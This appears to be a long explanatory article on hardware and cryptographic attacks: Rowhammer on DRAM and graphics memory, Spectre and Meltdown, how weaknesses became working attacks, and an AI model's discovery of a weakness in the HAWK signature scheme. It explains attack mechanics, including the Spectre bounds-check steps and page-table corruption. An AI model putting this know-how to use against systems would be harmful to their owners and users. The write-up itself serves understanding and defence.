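Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory that belongs to other programs or to the operating system, whereas timing and speculative execution attacks let an attacker read secrets. The attacking program does this just by reading its own memory repeatedly. The industry had known of the effect since at least 2012, according to SecurityWeek's *“Rowhammer” Flaw in DRAM Allows Privilege Escalation*, but nobody publicly discussed its security implications until June 2014.

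### Leaking charge

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, called a cell. The charge slowly leaks away, so the computer has to restore it, usually every 64 milliseconds, in a process called refresh.

The cells form rows, which are grouped into banks. To read even one byte, the chip copies the whole row into a buffer, which drains the cells, and then writes the contents back. Each such activation slightly disturbs the neighboring rows, and their cells lose a little charge. Normally the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The problem appeared as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together.

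Ordinary programs rarely cause this because the processor's cache usually handles repeated reads. Even when a read reaches the memory chip, the row stays open in the buffer, so reading it again doesn't reactivate it. An attacker has to bypass the cache and alternate between rows of the same bank.

### The 2014 study

Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs published the first detailed study of the effect in June 2014, and *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the study. Members of the group recall in *Retrospective* (2023) that they already knew of similar errors in flash memory when they started testing DRAM in the summer of 2012.

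The researchers tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found errors in 110. The oldest faulty module was from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 failed. In the worst case, 139,000 activations of a row were enough to cause an error. At the fastest rate tested, one activation every 55 nanoseconds, that takes about 7.6 milliseconds, far less than the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. The errors disappeared when they refreshed the memory at least every 8 milliseconds.

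Kim and his colleagues also caused errors on ordinary computers with a program a few lines long. It flipped more than 20,000 bits in a 2-gigabyte module on each of two Intel machines, but only 59 on an AMD machine. More than 70 percent of the faulty cells flipped in all ten tests, so an attacker could find out in advance which bits would flip.

The researchers wrote that with some engineering effort they could probably turn their program into an attack that "hijacks control of the system", but they left this to others. Many people doubted that it could be done. Black Hat's *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), the summary of a conference talk, says that most people still saw Rowhammer as only a reliability issue, apparently because the flips depended on chance. No one doubted that the flips happened, but whether anyone could do something useful with them remained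 theoretical.

### From a random flip to full control

Nine months later, Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, published a blog post describing two working attacks (Seaborn and Dullien, 2015). The more serious one let an ordinary program take over a Linux computer.

An operating system gives each program its own set of addresses and uses page tables to translate them into physical memory locations. Memory is divided into pages, typically 4 kilobytes each, and each entry in a page table contains the number of one page. Programs can't write to page tables, so they can reach only the pages the operating system has given them. But page tables are stored in the same DRAM as everything else, so their bits can flip too.

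If a bit flips in the page number, the entry points to a different page. A random page is probably of no use to the attacker, so Seaborn and Dullien first filled most of the memory with page tables. Their program repeatedly asked the operating system to map the same file into its address space. The file took up little room, but each mapping needed its own page tables. They could fill 3 gigabytes this way in about three seconds. When a bit flip changed a page number, the entry probably pointed to another of the program's own page tables. The program could edit that table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any page in the machine, including those of the operating system.

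A flip is useful only if the resulting page number is within the machine's memory. Changing the highest bit from 0 to 1 makes the number too large, while changing the lowest bit still gives a valid page. Because flips tend to recur in the same cells, the program could first look for a suitable cell and then get the operating system to put a page table there.

Seaborn and Dullien's other attack escaped from Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted programs safely. Google fixed this by banning the cache-flushing instruction in those programs. Operating systems could not ban it in ordinary programs because processors had no way to block it. Seaborn and Dullien also warned that it would be serious if a script in a web page could flip bits without that instruction. Another team showed that this was possible later the same year.

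### Error correction and targeted refresh

The simplest defense was to refresh memory more often, but refreshing it often enough to prevent every error uses more power and reduces speed. Servers also had error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Kim and his colleagues had already found up to four flips in one 64-byte block and warned that simple error correction could not stop them all. Researchers later bypassed error correction on DDR3, the memory generation of the time, and then on its successor, DDR4. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes ECC.fail, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, as the first complete attack on DDR4 servers with error correction.

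Manufacturers built a defense called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into DDR4 chips. It monitors for rows that a program activates unusually often and gives their neighbors an extra refresh. According to *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, manufacturers claimed that TRR had solved the problem. But a chip has little room to track rows, so some versions of TRR count activations for only about 16 rows in each bank, and others just sample recent activations.

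In 2020 the TRRespass attack overwhelmed this defense by hammering many decoy rows along with the ones next to the target. It flipped bits on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. Blacksmith, its successor, worked on all 40 modules tested, according to *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026). TRRespass activated all rows equally often, so it spent much of its time on decoys. Blacksmith automatically searched for irregular patterns that hammered the rows next to the target harder and still went undetected.

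Meanwhile, the chips had become easier to disturb. Hu and colleagues cite a minimum of about 139,000 activations to flip a bit in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type of memory used in phones. So attackers gained both from better methods and from manufacturers making memory denser.

### Phoenix

DDR5, the next generation, had more elaborate defenses, and manufacturers did not disclose how they worked. *Phoenix*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, says many people came to believe DDR5 had effectively solved the problem.

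In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google announced the Phoenix attack on DDR5 chips from SK Hynix, one of the largest memory makers. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out how the chips' hidden defense behaved. It had far fewer blind spots than TRR in DDR4, and these were spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attacker has to stay synchronized with thousands of consecutive refreshes. Earlier methods lost synchronization, so the team developed one that detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing.

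The Phoenix Rowhammer attack flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and took full control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds (The Hacker News, *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds*, 2025). According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, it was the first such takeover of a standard desktop computer with DDR5. The error correction built into DDR5 chips did not prevent it.

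Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the test systems, and the researchers recommended it to owners. Nobody can update the chips themselves, so the researchers expect them to remain vulnerable for many years. All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, so the result doesn't show how well other companies' DDR5 resists the attack.

### Graphics cards

Graphics cards have their own memory, usually GDDR or, in the most powerful AI chips, HBM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) became the first to flip bits in this memory, using an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight flips in four of the card's 384 banks, after about 30 hours. Still, they could use flips like these to damage another user's AI model on the same card, reducing its accuracy from its original 80 percent.

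So few flips suggested that graphics memory was quite resistant. But in 2026 three teams showed that an attacker could use flips on the card to take over the whole computer. Like Seaborn and Dullien, they corrupted page tables, in this case the ones the card keeps in its own memory. Entries in these tables can also point to the computer's main memory, so an attacker who controls them may be able to reach beyond the card.

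Hu and her colleagues tested 25 graphics cards for GDDRHammer. They found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight cards from the next generation, which have a different type of memory. The rows on the A6000 are not in address order, so the team first had to work out which rows were physically adjacent. They then hammered the target row from both sides during the part of each refresh interval that the defense did not cover. Once they had found a suitable flip, their attack took an average of 63 seconds to reach the computer's main memory.

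GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, targets a different level of the page tables. It produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 gaming card and opened a command line with full control of the computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

Both attacks work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access, and many Linux systems leave it off by default. The third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even with the IOMMU on. The researchers corrupted data in the few areas of main memory that the card is still allowed to change. NVIDIA's driver, which runs with full privileges, trusted that data, which let them take over the operating system.

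All three attacks assumed that the card's error correction was off. This was realistic, since error correction slows the card by up to 10 percent and takes up 6 percent of its memory, and two cloud companies rented out such cards without it. NVIDIA had advised worried owners in 2025 to turn it on. The attacks caused so few bit flips that two flips rarely fell close enough together to defeat the correction.

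In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that this was no longer enough. The researchers noticed that all the earlier attacks had in effect activated every row equally often, as TRRespass had. Some teams had tried to hammer the important rows more often, as in Blacksmith, but the card merges repeated requests for the same data into one. Lin and colleagues found a way to prevent the merging. They also found that the card's defense acted only about once in every 72 refresh intervals.

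| Attack | Flips per bank on an RTX A6000 | Takeover of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2 | Not shown |
| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | Even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | Even with error correction on |

The GDDRHammer figure comes from four banks on one card, and the average over all 16 vulnerable cards was 129. The number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year, although the hardware had not changed.

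With that many flips, some fall close together. If three bits are wrong, the error correction can treat them as a single error somewhere else, flip that bit too, and return the damaged data without a warning. Two wrong bits trigger an alarm, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, and the attack can finish in less than one millisecond. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team found 94 double errors, 26 of them suitable, and one suitable triple error. The search took four days and the attack under two minutes. The double errors led to a takeover only with the IOMMU off, so getting past both the error correction and the IOMMU depended on the one triple error.

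An attacker can also crash the card about once an hour. After nine double errors in one bank, which the team caused within 18 hours, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for a free replacement.

Lin and his colleagues studied four models but showed a takeover with error correction on for only one, the A6000, because they had rented the other three from a cloud company that did not let them turn error correction on. They found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM or with newer kinds of GDDR memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a takeover with error correction on for all four models. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026) said the attack "in theory can bypass" error correction, although Lin and his colleagues had already done it.

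NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, the company still recommends error correction, along with turning on the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. Google had paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward.

### Counting every activation

TRR fails because it relies on guesses about which rows a program is hammering. In 2014 Kim and his colleagues proposed a defense that works without this information. Each time the computer closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbors with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000. At that probability, if a program hammers a row 139,000 times, the chance that a given neighbor is never refreshed is less than 1 in 10^30. In their tests the defense slowed programs by 0.2 percent. But the probability has to rise as memory becomes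 more fragile. If 4,800 activations are enough to flip a bit, a probability of 1 in 1,000 would leave a given neighbor without a refresh about 9 percent of the time.

The memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, has since adopted a different solution, called Per Row Activation Counting, which gives every row its own counter. When a count gets too high, the chip signals the memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighboring rows. Decoys are useless against this because the chip tracks every row rather than a subset.

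*Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the counters take up space on the chip and that updating one at every activation makes memory slower. Counting activations is also only an optional feature of DDR5, and Hu and colleagues note that processors did not even use an older DDR5 command that gives chips extra time for such refreshes. A count of activations also doesn't capture every kind of disturbance. *ScaleDisturb* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect, RowPress, in which a program flips bits by keeping a row open for a long time.

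### Outside the laboratory

No Rowhammer attack on real victims is publicly known, eleven years after the first demonstrated takeover. An attacker must be able to run a program on the victim's machine, and someone who can do that often has easier options, such as exploiting an ordinary software bug.

Heckel and colleagues also found that the attack is much less reliable outside the laboratory. They handed out thousands of USB sticks with a program that ran the best available tools automatically, and between December 2024 and June 2025 they received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 12.5 percent of those sets, whereas Blacksmith had flipped bits in all 40 modules tested. In more than half of the tests, the tools failed to determine how the computer assigns addresses to rows of memory, which most attacks require. The tools for DDR4 also relied on a memory setting that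 ordinary programs usually can't use on a victim's computer.

A low share of computers with bit flips therefore doesn't mean the others had sound memory. Heckel and his colleagues suspect that people underestimate how vulnerable DDR5 is because the tools for testing it are still poor. They consider 10 to 20 percent of computers enough to interest real attackers, and think better tools could raise the share to 20 to 40 percent.

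## Speculative execution: Spectre, Meltdown and the warnings before them

Researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, on 3 January 2018. Unlike Rowhammer, which began as a reliability fault in memory chips, these attacks exploit a shortcut that designers deliberately built into nearly every fast processor. They let a program read memory it has no permission to read, and they extract the data by timing the cache, much as earlier attackers did to steal AES keys.

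### Working ahead

Fetching a value from main memory takes around 200 clock cycles, and a processor that waited each time would waste most of its time. Fast processors therefore work ahead. In out-of-order execution, the processor runs later instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. In speculative execution, it also predicts which path a program will take when the value that decides the path hasn't arrived, based on what happened before. It saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the saved copy and takes the correct path.

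When a processor guesses wrong, it undoes everything the program can see directly, but not changes to the cache. Data that it fetched by mistake stays there, so the next read of that data is faster. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that wrong guesses did not matter for security because the processor reverses their results.

### Spectre, one byte at a time

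The simplest form of Spectre needs a piece of victim code like this one, in which the attacker supplies x:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The code is correct. Its first line, a bounds check, keeps anyone from reading past the end of array1. Suppose array1 has 16 entries, and a secret byte with the value 75 is stored 5,000 places after the array's start.

1. The attacker calls the code a few times with valid values of x, such as 3 or 7. The branch predictor, the part of the processor that makes the guesses, comes to expect that the check will succeed.
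2. The attacker removes array1_size and array2 from the cache and calls the code with x = 5,000. While the processor waits for array1_size, it guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret 75.
3. Still on the wrong path, the processor multiplies 75 by 256 and reads entry 19,200 of array2, which puts that entry in the cache. Then array1_size arrives, and the processor discards the 75 and everything it calculated from it.
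4. The attacker times a read of entries 0, 256, 512 and so on. Only entry 19,200 is fast, and 19,200 / 256 = 75.

Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value in a different block of the cache, so the attacker can tell the values apart. On one Intel laptop, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the read. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second with unoptimized code.

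The Spectre paper also describes a JavaScript version of the attack that read the private memory of the Chrome browser running it. JavaScript can't use the processor's cache-flushing instruction, so the script pushed data out of the cache by reading about 2,000 other addresses. Chrome had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the script used a second thread that counted continuously as its clock.

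Another form of Spectre exploits jumps whose destination the program looks up in memory. The attacker's program repeatedly makes a similar jump to an address of its choice, which trains the processor to predict that address. On the processors tested, the predictor did not separate one program's jumps from another's, so when the victim reached its own jump, the processor briefly ran the victim's code at the address the attacker had chosen. The attacker picks an address where a few existing instructions happen to leak data.

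Horn (2018), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, used this from inside a virtual machine to read the host computer's memory. Preparation took 10 to 30 minutes on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. He also used the bounds-check form to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. He had not found any suitable code already in the Linux kernel, so he used a feature that let ordinary users load small programs into it.

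### Meltdown

Meltdown doesn't need victim code. In 2018 operating systems normally included the kernel's memory in every program's set of addresses, because that made switching between program and kernel faster. The kernel's addresses usually covered all or most of the computer's physical memory. Kernel pages were marked so that the processor would refuse ordinary programs access to them.

In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found that Intel processors enforced memory permissions too late. Their program reads a forbidden byte and uses it to choose which entry of its own array to read, as in Spectre. The processor fetches the byte while it checks the permission. By the time it raises an error and discards the byte, it has often already run the next instructions and loaded the array entry into the cache. The program then recovers from the error and times reads from its array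 to find the cached entry, which reveals the byte.

Handling the error takes much of the attack's time. Some Intel chips have a feature called TSX that groups instructions and cancels the whole group if one fails, without raising an error. With TSX, the attack ran four times as fast and misread only 0.02 percent of the data.

| Attack | What it read | KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre, bounds check (Kocher and colleagues) | Memory of a test program | 10 |
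| Spectre, bounds check (Horn) | Linux kernel memory | 2 |
| Spectre, jumps (Horn) | Host's memory, from a virtual machine | 1.5 |
| Meltdown, handling the error | Kernel memory | 123 |
| Meltdown with TSX | Kernel memory | 503 |

Copying 8 gigabytes at the highest rate would take about four and a half hours, but an attacker who knows where to look needs far less time. Lipp and colleagues recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

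The Meltdown paper reports that the attack did not work on AMD or ARM processors, although those chips also ran instructions past a forbidden read, and says a faster version might succeed. Giner's lecture slides, *Transient Execution* (2024), list some ARM designs as vulnerable and AMD's as apparently unaffected. Spectre worked on Intel, AMD and ARM chips.

### What the 1995 paper warned of

After the disclosure, people found an apparent warning more than twenty years old. In *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) analyzed Intel's processors under an NSA program for evaluating commercial products. They argued that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software, and that this was getting harder to justify as chips became more complex. They also warned that the cache could serve as a covert timing channel.

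In a covert channel, a program with access to a secret deliberately passes it to another program, here by changing what is in the cache. Spectre and Meltdown also use the cache, but the victim doesn't cooperate. Instead, the attacker makes the processor send the secret. The 1995 paper appeared months before the Pentium Pro, Intel's first x86 chip with speculative execution. Hackaday (2018) credited the paper with warning about data that enters the cache across privilege boundaries, and concluded that the vulnerabilities were old but had taken twenty years to exploit. That gives the paper too much credit, since it described only one part of the attack, though its general complaint about scrutiny has held up better.

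At least one early reader remembered the paper for something else. A 1996 mailing-list post, *Re: trusting the processor chip*, recalled a paper from the same conference, apparently this one, as a list of bugs in Intel chips, including byte sequences that stopped the processor.

### Fogh's negative result

The warning of July 2017 was much more specific. In *Negative Result*, Fogh (2017) described nearly all of Meltdown: reading a kernel address, using the result to choose a second address to read, and checking the cache after the error. He put 300 additions first, each dependent on the one before, to give the processor time to run the second read.

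Fogh tested the idea on an Intel laptop chip. When the program included the second read, the address it touched took an average of 71 cycles to read afterwards, compared with 286 without it. So the processor had continued past the forbidden read and left a trace. Fogh then put the value 4,096 at the kernel address, which should have moved the trace. The trace stayed where a zero would have put it, so he concluded that Intel's processors probably set the forbidden value to zero before passing it on.

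Lipp and colleagues also got zeros. They found that the processor zeroes the register as it raises the error, so the attack sometimes reads the register too late and gets a zero. Their program retries until it gets another value, and these retries may be all that Fogh's version lacked.

Despite the failure, Fogh wrote that he felt he had opened "a Pandora's box", because speculation ignored the boundary between program and kernel and its results leaked. He also suggested that attackers could influence what the processor speculates on, which is the idea behind Spectre. He was right about nearly everything except whether one particular chip exposed the data.

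### Four reports within months

Horn had already found both flaws in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018), and reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, eight weeks before Fogh's post. A team at Graz University of Technology, researchers at the company Cyberus and the cryptographer Paul Kocher also found one or both of them. According to a *Wired* article quoted by Gruber (2018), Intel told the Graz researchers that they were the fourth to report the new class of attack within months. Kocher called this "a crazy coincidence".

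Fogh disagreed. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018), he wrote that years of published work had come close to the flaw from every direction. Researchers had shown in 2013 that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before refusing it. This revealed where the kernel was in memory but not what it contained. In 2016 others found that branch prediction also leaked information. Everyone who started from these papers saw the same gap, though Fogh thinks most of them did not believe it contained a bug. When he pitched his idea in Graz in March 2017, he and two members of the team, Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz, were "super skeptical", and they decided to finish other projects first.

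The discoveries were also not entirely independent. In May 2017, Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* proposed a change to Linux called KAISER, which removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's set of addresses. He wanted to stop attackers from learning where the kernel was. Later that year, developers began pushing hard to get the change into Linux without fully explaining why. Schwarz found this suspicious, and Lipp and colleagues write that this activity made them start looking. Horn's confidential report had set off the repair effort, which then led other researchers to the flaw. The later conference version of the paper by Lipp and colleagues lists both Horn and Fogh as authors.

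### The defenses and what they cost

KAISER happened to stop Meltdown almost completely, because a program can't read memory that its page tables don't map. Linux adopted it under the name kernel page-table isolation, and Microsoft and Apple made similar changes. The fix slows the computer, which has to switch page tables whenever a program calls the kernel. Early estimates put the slowdown at 5 to 30 percent for certain specialized workloads, while companies that applied the fix reported little effect on general benchmarks. Intel told Fortune (2018) that the effect should not be significant for the average user.

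Spectre was harder to fix. A programmer can put an instruction after a bounds check that makes the processor wait for the result. Doing this after every check would make programs far too slow, so someone has to find the dangerous ones. Kocher and colleagues warned that these may be in code unrelated to security. To protect the vulnerable jumps, Google devised the retpoline, which replaces each one with a return instruction. Processors predict returns by a separate method, and the retpoline steers that prediction into a harmless loop.

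Intel also issued updates to its processors' internal code, some of which made computers restart unexpectedly. Benchmark scores on Intel's newest desktop and laptop chips fell by 2 to 14 percent. Browser makers reduced the precision of their clocks, and in 2018 Chrome began putting each website in its own process, so that a script could read only its own site's memory. This increased Chrome's memory use by roughly a tenth.

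Kocher and colleagues had called all such measures stop-gaps. In March 2018 Intel announced redesigned chips that would resist Meltdown and the attack on jumps, but not the bounds-check attack, which software still has to prevent.

### Later attacks

Two teams found Foreshadow within weeks of the first disclosure and published it in August 2018. The attack read secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, protected areas of memory that even the operating system is not supposed to be able to read. A variant crossed the boundaries between virtual machines.

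In May 2019 several groups showed that Intel chips also leaked from small internal buffers that hold data on its way to or from memory. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) described one of these attacks, which recovered data that the kernel had just written. Page-table isolation could not prevent this, because the program and the kernel shared the buffer that leaked the data.

Retbleed, which Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published in July 2022, defeated the retpoline. Attackers could manipulate how some AMD and Intel processors predicted returns, much as they had done with other jumps. Linux developers had discussed this problem on certain Intel chips in 2018 but kept retpolines there because the attack looked hard to carry out. The researchers found that the new fixes added a performance overhead of 14 percent on AMD and 39 percent on Intel.

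Two more attacks were published in August 2023. Downfall, by Daniel Moghimi, exploited an Intel instruction that collects scattered data from memory. Moghimi used the attack to steal another user's AES keys. Intel said its fix could slow some workloads by up to 50 percent. Inception, from ETH Zurich, planted false predictions during speculative execution. It worked on AMD's Zen processors, including the then-current Zen 4, where it leaked 39 bytes per second.

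By then processors had hardware that kept programs' predictions separate from the kernel's. In May 2025 two teams bypassed it. Branch Privilege Injection, from ETH Zurich, exploited a delay in how Intel's predictors update. If a program switched to the kernel at the right moment, the processor labeled the program's prediction as the kernel's. The attack read 5.6 kilobytes per second from an up-to-date Linux system. Training Solo, from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, made the kernel's own code train the predictor, so separating the predictions didn't help. It read up to 17 kilobytes per second on Intel chips.

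VMScape followed in September 2025. It let a customer's virtual machine read the memory of the program that runs it on the host, at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4. Developers had protected the host's kernel from its guests but had left this ordinary program exposed. The fix typically slowed systems by about 1 percent.

### No known victims

On 26 January 2018, the computer maker Dell said that nobody had reported real-world exploits of Spectre or Meltdown, and no victims have become publicly known since. But by the end of that month, the testing company AV-TEST had collected 139 samples of attack code, most of them apparently built from the researchers' own examples. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found a working Spectre exploit on VirusTotal, a site for scanning suspicious files. The exploit came from a commercial security-testing tool and could read the password file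 of a vulnerable Linux machine.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because these attacks leave no trace in ordinary logs. If there really were none, the fixes may be the reason. Vendors had seven months' notice, and the largest cloud companies were applying patches in the week of the disclosure. Browser makers closed off the route that would have exposed the most people.

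Attackers may also have had little use for the flaws. As with Rowhammer, they usually need to run a program on the victim's machine first, and Spectre has to be tailored to the victim's software. Intel noted that side channels reveal data but can't change or delete it, so an attacker still has to find something useful, such as a password. One Hackaday reader called the browser attack "a one in a billion moonshot" and said that attackers had a dozen easier methods in every other case.

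The fixes are the better explanation for the lack of known Meltdown attacks. Meltdown was fast and reliable, it worked on nearly every Intel computer, and anyone renting space on a shared server would have had an obvious use for it. The fixes explain less about Spectre. Computers exposed to Retbleed ran for years with a defense that did not work on them, yet nobody is known to have exploited this. Many memory chips are still vulnerable to Rowhammer, and nobody is known to have exploited them either.

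## What turned these weaknesses into working attacks

The weaknesses in the preceding sections took anywhere from no time to sixteen years to become working attacks.

| Weakness | First published | First demonstrated attack | First known use against identified victims | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 collisions | 1993 | 2004 | About 2010 (Flame) | 11, then 6 |
| SHA-1 collisions | 2005 | 2017 | None known | 12 |
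| RC4 in Wi-Fi (WEP) | 2001 | 2001 | 2005 (TJX, probably) | 0, then 4 |
| RC4 in web traffic | 2000 | 2015 | None known | 15 |
| CBC padding oracles | 2002 | 2003 | None known | 1 |
| Predictable IVs in CBC (BEAST) | 1995 | 2011 | None known | 16 |
| RSA padding (Bleichenbacher) | 1998 | 1998 | None known | 0 |
| Timing of RSA on web servers | 1995 | 2003 | None known | 8 |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | 2015 | None known | Under 1 |
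| Spectre and Meltdown | 2017 | 2018 | None known | Under 1 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. For RC4 in web traffic, the gap in the table starts with the oldest biases that the 2015 attack used. Starting from the first published attack on RC4 in TLS, in 2013, would shorten the gap from fifteen years to two.

The gaps were short when somebody only had to write the program, as with WEP and Rowhammer, and long when attackers lacked something they needed, such as enough computing power for SHA-1 or, for BEAST, a browser that ran scripts. All ten weaknesses in the table led to a demonstrated attack, so it can't show how often theoretical weaknesses do.

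### Six older drivers

Computation got cheaper, which let a team run the last phase of the SHA-1 collision on graphics cards. Better analysis also cut the work for an MD5 collision from 2^64 to 2^16 calls to its compression function.

Attackers also gained more access to their targets. Scripts let them choose what a victim's browser encrypted, as in BEAST, and shared cloud machines let them run programs on the same processor as their victims, as Spectre requires. Many systems answered unlimited queries, which let attackers recover keys from ASP.NET servers by sending thousands of forged requests.

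Some attackers combined flaws that were harmless separately, such as MD5 collisions and RapidSSL's predictable serial numbers. Others exploited old protocol versions that vendors had kept for compatibility, such as SSL 2.0 in the DROWN attack.

An attack's work factor reflects only computation and analysis. A SHA-1 collision depended on just those two things, so in 2012 Jesse Walker could forecast its price and come close. Nobody could have made a similar forecast for BEAST in 1995, because that attack also depended on other developments.

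### How much was hardware?

The published figures for SHA-1 give a rough estimate of how much each of these two contributed. In 2020 a collision took 2^61.2 computations and cost $11,000. At the same price per computation, the 2005 attack, which needed 2^69 computations, would have cost about $2.5 million, and brute force, which needs 2^80, about $5 billion. Analysis therefore cut the cost of a collision by a factor of about 450,000 overall, including a factor of about 220 after 2005.

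Hardware's contribution is less certain. The 2017 collision took 2^63.1 computations and cost at least $110,000, while the chosen-prefix collision of 2020 took slightly more, 2^63.4, and cost $45,000. The price of a computation therefore fell by a factor of about three in three years. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 240 between 2005 and 2020. Walker assumed that computing power would double every eighteen months, which gives a factor of about 1,000 over the same period.

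After 2005, hardware contributed at least as much as analysis. Over the whole period since 1995, analysis contributed more, because the 2005 attack had removed eleven bits at once. The two contributions can't be fully separated, since researchers had to redesign the attack to run it on graphics cards.

### HAWK

In 2026, AI models began to do some of the work of expert cryptanalysts at a price many organizations can afford. The clearest example involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST advanced it to the third round of a contest for additional signature standards. It was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine remaining candidates.

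A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK uses lattices with hundreds of dimensions. It starts with a very simple lattice and disguises it, like rotating a sheet of graph paper and describing the grid with long, slanted steps. The public key describes the disguised lattice, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures.

Lattices have symmetries, called automorphisms, which move the points but leave the grid unchanged, as a quarter turn does with square graph paper. Some are obvious and don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a less obvious one could look for the key in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. The effort needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this would halve HAWK's security in bits. But they had no such symmetry, and they wrote that their work "does not affect the security of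 HAWK".

About a year later, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. That is close to the lowest price for the main phase of the 2017 SHA-1 collision, which would have paid only for running a known method.

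Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain the attack, where n is 512 for the version called HAWK-512:

1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a second lattice, which has n dimensions.
2. A shortest vector in this lattice reveals the symmetry. The lattice is almost a plain grid. Apart from scaling, its points lie 1 apart in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 apart in the rest. A method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can therefore find the vector by searching only n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time, or 257 for HAWK-512.
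3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the symmetry into a key that can sign messages.

| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers provided as a target for cryptanalysts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a 96-core server. The attack is still impractical against the two versions meant for real use. Anthropic describes it as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but the estimated strength of these two versions, measured in bits, falls by only 28 and 37 percent.

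Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the contest the next day, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms. They explain on their website, *Hawk*, that simple fixes such as doubling the parameters would make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

Most of the mathematics behind the attack on HAWK already existed. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later in the week the attack was announced, and Anthropic had its attack by June, so the model may have brought the result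 forward by only weeks or months.

Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model to develop a different, weaker attack on HAWK, described in a draft dated 17 July.

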